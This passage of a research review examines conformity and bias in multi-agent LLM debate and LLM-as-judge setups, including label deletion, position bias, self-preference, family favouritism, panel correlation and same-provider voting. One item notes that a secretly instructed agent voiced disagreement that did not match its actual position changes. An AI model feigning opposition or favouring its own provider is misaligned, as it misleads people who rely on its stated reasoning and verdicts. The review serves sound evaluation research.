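The largest effect was for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without them, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. All four rates are multiples of 1/125, which suggests that they are based on as few as 125 disagreements. In a sample of that size, chance could move a gap near zero by about 0.18 in either direction. A fall of 0.584 is much too large to be noise, but many of the smaller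 coefficients could be. The same model's rates on mathematics are consistent with as few as 55 disagreements. If there were only 55, its coefficient of 0.092 comes from three fewer agents adopting their peer's answer and two more keeping their own. The shared sign of 18 values is better evidence of an effect than the size of any of the small ones.

The coefficients were larger in the second round, when agents were reading answers that the labels had already influenced. When Qwen2.5 7B read four disagreeing peers instead of one, its coefficient fell on every benchmark. An agent facing four peers is outnumbered with or without labels, so subtracting one condition from the other removes that effect and leaves only what the labels add. The drop therefore doesn't mean that four peers persuade less than one.

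Conformity on its own overstates how much peers influence agents, because some agents would have changed their answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider disputed exam questions without showing them any peer's answer, and 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent could see what its peers had chosen. The rate of change without seeing peers' answers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. This problem affects the IBC less, because much of the random switching happens both with and without labels and cancels in the subtraction.

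### Why wrongful changes fell more than useful ones

Following a peer helps when the peer is right, so Choi and colleagues track two more rates. *Subversion* is how often an agent that was right ends up wrong after debating a peer that was wrong, and *correction* is how often an agent that was wrong ends up right after debating a peer that was right. For Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, deleting the labels cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by only 14.9%.

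The belief model explains part of the difference. Suppose an agent has a belief mass of 4 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, and picks its answer at random in proportion to these masses, so it is sometimes wrong. With the earlier weights of 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, an agent that answered correctly switches after meeting a wrong peer with probability (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5, and an agent that answered wrongly switches after meeting a right peer with probability (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Weights of 2 each lower these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, a drop of 20% in the first and 14% in the second. Correction depends less on the extra weight that the label gives the peer, because the agent's own beliefs already favour the right answer.

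Choi and colleagues report only relative falls, but this arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain them. The two rates could have fallen by the same number of percentage points only if the subversion rate started at less than a quarter of the correction rate. That is hard to reconcile with a model that followed its peer in 80% of all disagreements. Without labels, the model may also have compared the two arguments more carefully.

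One of their transcripts, from Llama 3.1 8B, shows what this could look like. The question was about a baby whose diet included cow's-milk formula and who had persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. The agent correctly chose a temporary lactase deficiency. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, although the peer's reasoning pointed to lactose. With labels, the agent repeated its correct reasoning, said that the other agent had raised lactose intolerance, and then switched to the peer's letter. Without labels, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer.

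The group's accuracy hardly changed, however. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because deleting a label adds no new evidence about the question. A majority vote can also stay the same when a few agents change their answers. Hao and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. On disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.87% of the time after reading their peers' full reasoning, compared with 42.17% after reconsidering alone, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. When they tried to make agents less likely to adopt a peer's answer, agents made fewer useful changes as well as fewer harmful ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

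Studies disagree about whether agents that change their answers more often go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), changes from right to wrong were more common. Hao and colleagues counted at least as many useful changes as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The balance depends heavily on how many agents start with the right answer, since a team that is mostly right has more right answers to lose. It also depends on whether any peer has the right answer. Among GPT-4o agents that were wrong and did not change on their own, 49.2% had no such peer.

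### Order and wording change along with the labels

The two prompts differ in answer order as well as in labels. The labelled prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, whereas the unlabelled prompt puts them in random order. Zhang and colleagues found that the last solution in a prompt has the most influence, and they showed this most clearly with Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in the table. A model that ignored the labels but preferred the last answer would follow its peer under the labelled prompt and show no gap under the unlabelled one, so it would receive a positive coefficient. Some of the identity bias measured by the IBC may therefore be position bias.

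The instructions also favour the peer. The labelled prompt introduces the peer's text as "other agents' opinions" and then instructs the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. Read literally, "these agents' opinions" refers only to the peer's answer, whereas in the prompt without labels the same phrase covers both answers.

Two further conditions would settle how much the labels matter: labelled answers in random order, and unlabelled answers with the agent's own always first. If the gap for Qwen2.5 32B stayed near 0.6 in the labelled condition and near zero in the unlabelled one, the labels would be responsible.

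Randomizing the order puts the agent's own answer last half the time, so the order effect cancels on average, but order may still influence an agent in any single debate. Hao and colleagues found that the order of the peers' answers made little difference to GPT-4o on graduate science questions, so the size of the problem probably depends on the model.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model. The advice agreed, disagreed or was blank. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. In another version, the prompt credited the first answer to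 a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer about equally often whether the first answer was hidden (31.3%) or shown (33.2%). Showing the first answer therefore reduced changes only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

This is the opposite of the lean towards the peer that Choi and colleagues report. But when the prompt hid Gemma's answer in the same experiments, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. A model can thus hold on to an answer because it is its own and also overreact when someone disagrees, and the prompt may determine which tendency is stronger.

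*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found that hiding an agent's earlier answer can have a large effect on whether it gives in to its peers. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer to a factual question that the agent had just answered correctly. The table shows how often the agent adopted their answer.

| Model | Own answer visible | Own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% |
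| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Llama was the only model that gave in less when its answer was hidden. Its prompt format also differed, with the peers' statements arriving as a user's message, which may partly explain this. Anyone anonymising a debate should keep the agent's own answer in the prompt and delete only its label, as Choi and colleagues do.

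### Can an agent recognise its own answer?

An agent that can recognise its own style might favour its own answer even without a label. Choi and colleagues' main experiment can't test this, because all five agents are copies of one model and write too much alike for an agent to tell its own text from a peer's by style.

They also ran debates in which each agent had a different persona, such as a doctor, a psychologist or a programmer. Without labels, the gap was 0.083 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.055 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.071 for GPT-OSS 20B. An agent that recognised and preferred its own writing would have produced a negative gap, and all three are positive. But the personas in each debate still ran on the same model, so their styles may have been too similar to tell apart.

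Bandaru and colleagues mixed models in their political debates. The neutral agent did not side more with a Republican or Democratic agent that ran on the same model as it did. This suggests that sharing a model doesn't make agents agree more in debate, at least among small, older models whose assigned personas largely determined what they said.

An agent can also return to its earlier answer by working it out again. Ni and Zou asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, which requires identifying Spain. They then used a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. Even when the prompt hid the earlier answer and the agent gave in to its peers, they could still detect the country that led to the correct answer in all four models. In Qwen3.5 4B, strengthening that country's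 signal brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated country.

If such an agent prefers its first answer when nothing is labelled, it does so because it believes the answer is correct, not because the answer is its own. A test of style recognition has to separate these two causes. An experimenter could mix models from different companies, delete the labels and have a third model rewrite every answer in one neutral style. If agents favoured their own answers before the rewriting but not after, they were responding to style. Judges can also prefer their own writing, but they have no answer of their own to defend.

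### When the peer really is the expert

Labels can be useful when agents differ in skill. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, its peer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the peer is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

An agent that knows which answer is the expert's can follow it and be right 86% of the time. Without labels, it can only guess when the arguments look equally good.

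Choi and colleagues looked for this loss by comparing a "Doctor" persona with a general "Assistant" on the medical exam. Deleting the labels reduced conformity to the Doctor from 52.2% to 34.8% and to the Assistant from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both rates fell by a third, and agents had not favoured the Doctor before the labels were deleted. The test provides little evidence about real expertise because both personas ran on Qwen2.5 7B and scored about 80% alone. The rates are also consistent with samples as small as 23 disagreements with the Doctor and 14 with the Assistant.

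A lone expert is at a disadvantage even before anyone removes its label. Hao and colleagues built sets of four peer answers with a known number of correct ones. GPT-4o was right in 14.0% of cases when one of the four was correct, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Without a label, the expert has only its argument to counter the influence of the other peers.

Replacing "you" and "peer" with each debater's record on similar questions might be a better remedy. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. But overall it also gave contrary advice too much weight, so including a record in the prompt wouldn't guarantee a sensible response.

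### Debaters that keep their positions

Debate rarely changed models' answers in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026). Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Depending on the committee, 92.2% to 96.6% of the models' final choices matched their initial ones.

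Much of the apparent conflict with Choi and colleagues comes from the denominator. Their conformity rate counts only disagreements, whereas Qian counts every agent, including those whose peers agreed from the start. Under neutral instructions, 64.7% to 92.4% of replies strongly agreed with the message they were answering. The most conformist case in the earlier study, Qwen2.5 32B on the medical exam, would look just as stable if all its answers were counted. If it had 125 disagreements among its 1,360 answers and changed its answer in 80.8% of them, then about 93% of all its answers stayed the same, assuming that agents who agreed with their peer kept their answers.

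The denominator doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies. Qian's breakdown of the two-member debates implies that, after a peer pushed back, an agent changed its choice about 22% of the time when the members were copies of one model or versions of GPT-5.6, and about 11% of the time when they came from different companies. Conformity in the labelled debates of Choi and colleagues ranged from 23% to 80%. The comparison is rough, because a peer can object to an agent's reasons while choosing the same option.

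Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The opposed agent changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, a difference that chance could easily explain. But its messages were far more likely to express disagreement with its peer, so disagreement in the text is a poor guide to whether an agent is changing its position.

The instructions could explain some of this stability. Qian told agents that their position could remain unchanged and that they should not change it "merely because you were asked to report it", whereas Choi and colleagues asked for an updated response. Qian's agents also saw their own earlier answer, and seeing their own answer made three of the four models tested by Ni and Zou harder to move. Qwen3.8-27B's probability for the option it went on to hold rose from 45.9% with the question alone to 93.0% once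 its own answer was in the prompt. That answer included written reasons, so some of the increase may reflect the reasoning and not just the commitment.

The task probably matters as well. A survey question has no correct answer for a peer to point out, and agents with the same information have few new facts to offer each other. A model can also stick to its answer on a factual question when it knows the fact well. Ni and Zou used only facts that the model had already shown it knew, and a single peer stating a wrong answer changed the model's answer in at most 10% of cases.

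It is harder to say how much the newer models contribute, because no study ran old and new models through the same debate. Recent models in the other studies did not consistently keep their answers. Qwen3-Plus changed most of its disputed answers without any input from other agents, and changing one line of Qwen3.5 4B's prompt raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%. An experiment could separate the explanations by running both prompts with both generations of models on exam questions where the agents initially disagree.

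## Judges that favour a position or their own writing

Unlike chess, a debate about free museums or a comparison of how two agents handled a complaint has no rule that determines the winner, so many experimenters let a language model decide. The judge's verdict is then often the only score. If two debaters are equally good but the judge picks the one listed first 60% of the time, the results will look the same as if that debater were more skilled.

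The same is true if the judge favours a debater that runs on the same model as itself.

### What a swap test shows

When a swap test shows a judge two answers, X and Y, in both orders, the two verdicts can combine in four ways.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Same winner |
| X | Y | Same position, so the verdict flips |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
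| Tie | X | Tie in one order only |

One test for position bias shows a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that has to name a winner either picks the same answer both times or changes its verdict. If it changes its verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the test works without knowing which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularised this test and found that most judges of the time favoured the first answer.

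Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran the test on summaries of 200 recent science articles, written by four models. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first, and 57% after they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after them. The table shows how often a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. Where judges could declare a tie, a tie in only one order counts as a disagreement.

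| Judge | Forced choice, article first | Forced choice, article last | Ties allowed, article first | Ties allowed, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 37.7% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.2% | 23.7% | 38.6% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 69.8% | 30.8% |

When forced to choose, the judges picked a different summary after the order was swapped for 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight settings, they favoured the position next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, it chose whichever summary came second for 25.5% of pairs and whichever came first for 7%. A judge known to favour the first answer may therefore favour the second after a small change to the prompt.

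Some flips are noise. To measure that noise, Zarei and colleagues sent each prompt three times for 50 of the articles, with the article last. Under forced choice, GPT-4o mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 4.1%, GPT-5 mini 12.8% and GPT-OSS 120B 14.9%. If order had no effect, swapping the summaries would change verdicts about as often as repeating the prompt does. By that comparison, order explains nearly all of GPT-4o mini's flips, but noise could explain more than half of GPT-OSS 120B's.

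Without repeated runs, a little arithmetic can still rule out noise in some cases. Suppose a judge picks X with probability *p* whatever the order. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this ceiling to four older families of open models. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so noise alone can't explain either. A judge that ignored the answers and took the first with probability *q* would flip at a rate of *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were below the ceiling, but that doesn't clear them. GPT-4o mini was below it too, at 45.9%, and its flips were almost all due to order.

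### Ties and scoring scales

A judge that can declare a tie doesn't have to pick a winner when it can't tell two answers apart. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, adding this option reduced flips in seven of the eight settings but increased total disagreement between the two orders in six. With the article first, GPT-5 mini's flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but in another 26.4% of pairs it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option in one pair out of 1,200, yet its flips rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning ties in the prompt seems to have changed how it chose between the summaries.

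Allowing ties worked better when the judge first assessed each summary in writing on its own, then compared the two on four criteria, such as factual consistency and fluency. Ties and written assessments together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. This baseline makes the improvement look larger, because splitting the verdict into criteria had itself increased disagreement in seven of eight settings. The combined method also produced less disagreement than a plain forced choice in seven of eight settings, though the reduction was usually smaller. That second comparison is slightly inexact, because it sets verdicts on single criteria against overall verdicts.

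The combined method also produced few winners. The same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and 51% to 67% were ties both times. A leaderboard built on such verdicts would need many more contests to separate the players. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always declared a tie would be consistent too. The study had no human ratings to check the verdicts against.

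A judge that scores one answer at a time can still favour a position, because it usually chooses from a *rubric*, a list of scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated this list so that each score from 1 to 5 appeared equally often in each place. A judge that ignored order would then pick each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first place, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B was almost even.

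The order of the rubric changed which of four candidate answers came top on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test, so the bias did more than raise or lower every score equally. When a single prompt asked about several criteria, their order also shifted the scores.

Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human raters for strongly biased judges, but made little difference for judges with little bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

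### The last word in a debate

A swap test can't reverse the speeches of a finished debate, so *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tests for a preference for the side that speaks last by balancing the sample instead. It uses 1,300 debates from a public website, selected so that each side spoke last equally often and the last speaker won the audience vote in exactly half. A judge that agreed with the audience would therefore pick the last speaker 50% of the time.

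GPT-3.5 picked the closing side in about 64% of the debates it decided when the sides were labelled A and B, and in 63% to 67% with three other pairs of labels. GPT-4 favoured the closing side too. The labels also affected GPT-3.5's choices. It picked the side arguing against the motion 53% of the time when that side was labelled B and 76% when it was labelled −1.

These are old models, but if newer judges also give extra weight to whatever they read last, as GPT-3.5 does, that may explain part of the second debater's success in Carro and colleagues' debates.

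*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also reports a position bias in its judges and a concern that they preferred longer arguments. Self-preference was not a concern in its main debates because the same model argued both sides, so any preference for its style would have helped both equally. When different models debate each other, such a preference could favour one side.

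### When preferring one's own answer is a bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. That alone proves nothing, because its answers may be better. The comparison needs a reference, such as trusted raters who don't know who wrote what or, in mathematics, an answer key. The excess is

excess = share the judge awards to itself − share the reference awards to it

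If the raters prefer the judge's answers in 62 cases, the excess is 70 − 62 = 8 percentage points.

A judge can have a small excess of wins and still give many wrong verdicts. Suppose it awarded itself 54 of the 62 comparisons it deserved to win. To end up with an excess of 8, it must also have awarded itself 16 of the 38 it deserved to lose, because the 8 wins it missed offset half of those 16. A judge that awarded itself all 62 deserved wins and only 8 undeserved ones would have the same excess.

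Even the 16 undeserved wins may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of that question, and might have preferred any wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each question on which the judge's answer was inferior, they replaced it with an inferior answer from another model and asked for a new verdict. The difference is the part that authorship could explain:

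self-preference = Pr(judge picks its own inferior answer) − Pr(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

The table gives some of their results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
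| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference also appeared when the judge read an answer it had not written. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because a judge that chose at random would pick its own inferior answer half the time, and the older measure would count every one of those picks. The remaining differences in percentage points are more informative, and some are large. They tend to be largest in the bigger models, although the figures for the two biggest models in the table come from fewer than 60 questions each.

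Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a judge supports its own wrong answer only because it rates that answer as correct, whoever wrote it. They kept only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge, and the results were similar but less precise.

### Judges and their relatives

In most contests, models don't grade their own text, but they often grade text from a smaller or older model in the same family. Awuni and colleagues studied this case with 9,312 judgments in which every family judged every pairing of families and no model judged its own text.

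A test for family bias should compare how often different judges support the same candidate. Comparing how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports others makes judges from a strong family look biased, because all judges support that family more often. In the table, a win in both orders counts as 100% support, and a pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped counts as 50%.

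| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Misleading comparison within one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Each judge gave its own family's answers 7.6 points more than other judges did. The last column makes Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

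The effect persisted when the analysis took account of two human raters' verdicts. Those raters agreed on only two thirds of the items, so their verdicts can't rule out small differences in quality. The true preference may be larger than the table shows. Counting a flipped pair as half a win for each side cancels the effect of order, but it erases any preference for a relative in that pair. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the average difference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Steadier judges are overrepresented in that subset, but it shows how order bias can mask family preference.

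A judge has even less to base its score on in an open-ended conversation than in a comparison of two answers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customers whose flight, hotel or delivery had gone wrong. Four models served as both agents and judges, and the judges scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how fairly the agent had treated the customer. The researchers put each judge's scores on a common scale and subtracted the average of the other three judges' scores. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

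| Judge | Advantage for its own model | Largest advantage for another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.07 (Qwen3 32B) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.19 | 0.05 (GPT-4o mini) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.13 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.07 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

All four judges were most generous to their own model. With seven agents and independent judges, that would happen by chance about once in 2,400 tries. But only Llama and Qwen clearly favoured their own model over the others. Llama's preference for its own model was 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

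GPT-5's small preference for itself did not extend to other OpenAI models. It gave GPT-4o an advantage of 0.03 and GPT-4o mini a disadvantage of 0.12. This measure also compares each judge with other judges rather than with people, so a judge that recognised its own model's real strengths better than the others did would look biased.

The preferences hardly affected the ranking. All four judges put GPT-5 first, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which placed itself second. Each judge's average scores put the seven agents in the same order, except that DeepSeek swapped Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores were close. A preference this size matters mainly when agents are nearly equal.

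GPT-OSS 120B showed no clear self-preference in the summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues, where it was both a writer and a judge. When judges had to pick a winner and saw the article first, it chose its own summaries in 55.1% of their comparisons, and the other three judges chose them in 55.3%. The gap stayed within 1.5 points in every version of the test. Judges disagreed much more about Qwen3 235B's summaries, which GPT-4o mini rated 13 to 15 points above the other judges' average. One model on one task can't rule out self-preference elsewhere, but the GPT-4o mini scores show that a judge can give unusual scores without favouring its own or a related model's writing.

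### Recognition, familiarity or quality

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises three main explanations that researchers have proposed for self-preference. One is that a model recognises its own writing and rewards it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

That is a correlation, and later results cast doubt on the preference itself. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on news summaries with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries, so if they recognised their own work, they did not favour it. However, GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, and human raters might have judged differently.

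Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar, not because they recognise it as theirs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a judge may prefer text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is predictable to it because it used those probabilities to choose the words. This would also explain why judges favour related models, which learn from similar data and write in similar ways.

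Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The typical token had a probability of about 50% in answers from models in the judge's own family, compared with about 25% in answers from unrelated models. When they added predictability to a statistical model that already accounted for quality, length and style, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since good writing may be both easier to predict and more deserving of a win. A proper test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

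A text's familiarity to a judge also only weakly predicts individual verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had judges choose between answers in different languages. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation between how unpredictable an answer was to the judge and how strongly the judge preferred it was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when answers were equally predictable, so judges evidently respond to features of a text that predictability doesn't capture.

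The third explanation is that the preferred answers are better. Chen and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, largely because their answers were more often right. This explains much of the raw preference, but not the 19 and 23 points that remained in Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, because those figures cover only questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong.

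Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce a judge's self-preference. Chen and colleagues reported a reduction, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects with the control in place, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning.

The explanations suggest different remedies. Hiding the debaters' names doesn't remove a bias towards familiar text, because a judge that scores predictable text higher will still favour a related model. Rewriting both sides' speeches in a neutral style might help, but the rewriting model has its own style, which would be familiar to judges related to it.

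### What a panel can and can't cancel

Several judges from different companies should be fairer than one, as long as their biases point in different directions, as family preferences do. If each of four judges gives models from its own family about 7 points more and the panel averages their verdicts, a candidate gains a little under 2 points when one judge is from its family, about 3.5 when two are, and the full 7 when all four are. If every candidate has one judge from its family on the panel, most of the advantage cancels out, though a family with a stronger preference still gains slightly.

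Awuni and colleagues compared their balanced panel of four with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The outcome, whether a win or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism explains at most part of this, because removing any one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. With Gemma as the only judge, 58.3% of outcomes changed, mostly because Gemma's verdicts followed position so closely.

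Order bias doesn't cancel in the same way when the judges share it. Overall, the four judges in that study chose the first answer in 78% of single showings. Adding a fifth judge with the same bias would only make the wrong result look more certain. Showing each pair in both orders removes the first answer's advantage without adding judges.

Judges also share mistakes that have nothing to do with order or family. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task on which 100 people had labelled every item. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

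*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) · φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

By the same formula, a panel of similar models is equivalent to fewer independent votes. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Three judges would be equivalent to 2.3 independent votes if every pair had the lowest correlation, and to 1.4 if every pair had the highest. If models from the same family make more of the same mistakes, a panel drawn from one family would be less independent as well as prone to favouritism.

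The panel was right on 72.0% of items, but judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The panel's best member scored 71.8% alone, and on two similar tasks the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise did not show, in any of seven comparisons, that the median of three or four judges was better than the best single judge among them.

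A panel is still a safer choice than a single judge, because the organiser of a debate rarely knows in advance which judge is best. The nine judges' published error rates average 32.5%, so a judge picked at random would have been right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points below the panel's accuracy. But even a unanimous verdict deserves less confidence than it seems to, because when all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

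### Ranking by peers without self-votes

Models can also judge contests in which they compete. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models from 2024 answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, from 1 (best) to 6, with the model names removed and the order shuffled.

This set-up allows a check for self-preference without an outside reference. If no model favoured itself, the ranks that the six models gave their own answers would average about 3.5, because the strong models' high ranks would balance the weak models' low ones. The published ranks average 3.14 on general questions, 3.25 in mathematics and 3.16 in Chinese, so on average the models ranked themselves about a quarter to a third of a rank too high.

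The individual gaps vary much more. On general questions, Claude 3 Opus gave itself an average rank of 3.21, where lower is better, and its peers gave it 4.07. In mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself worse than its peers did, at 3.22 against 2.55. The paper says at one point that GPT-4o "improves" by 0.408 places when its peers rank it, but the number went up, so its peers ranked it worse than it ranked itself.

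Gao and colleagues then combined the six rankings, once with self-votes and once without, using the *Kemeny–Young* method, which finds the order that contradicts the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. No model's average place moved by more than about 0.3, and they conclude that combining the rankings largely removes the bias.

A shift of that size can still change the winner. In mathematics, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o came first when self-votes counted, at 2.25 against 2.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, Sonnet came first, at 2.33 against 2.51 for GPT-4o. Each test had only about 50 questions, so neither lead is reliable. The order of the six models stayed the same on the other two tests.

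Dropping self-votes did not bring the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. A self-vote is only one of six votes and reflects quality to some extent, so removing it helps little on average, though doing so is still a sensible precaution in a close contest.

The rule also leaves in votes from models made by the same company as the model that wrote the answer. These made up two of the five models ranking each answer. If their votes were excluded too, the GPT-4o and Claude models could rank only each other's answers, and no voter could compare a Claude answer with a GPT-4o answer. A peer ranking that excludes same-company votes therefore needs voters from at least three companies.

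## Players that favour their own model or provider

Related models can also favour one another in games where the players choose the winner. The main evidence comes from Agent Island, a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which language models talk, form alliances and vote each other out. Murphy (2026) ran 999 games with 49 models and published the logs.

### A jury of eliminated players

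Each game has seven players. The program draws them at random without repeats, so a model never meets a copy of itself, though it may meet other models from the same company. It also gives them meaningless names such as PXBB, which hide the models behind them. Five elimination rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. In random order, each player picks another player for a private conversation.
2. In a new random order, each player tells the whole group why it should stay.
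3. Everyone still in the game votes privately to remove one player and gives a reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and the program breaks ties at random.
4. All seven players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

Two players remain. Each makes a final pitch, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner.

To measure same-provider preference, Murphy used only the final votes in which the two finalists came from different companies. Each vote gives two observations, one for each finalist, and the regression is

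*y*(*i*, *j*) = α(provider of *j*) + β · *s*(*i*, *j*) + error

Here *y* is 1 if voter *i* chose finalist *j* and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if the two share a provider and 0 otherwise. The term α is the rate at which other providers' models choose finalists from *j*'s provider, and β is how much that rate rises when the voters are the provider's own models. If other providers' models chose OpenAI finalists 55% of the time and β were 8 percentage points, OpenAI voters would choose them 63% of the time.

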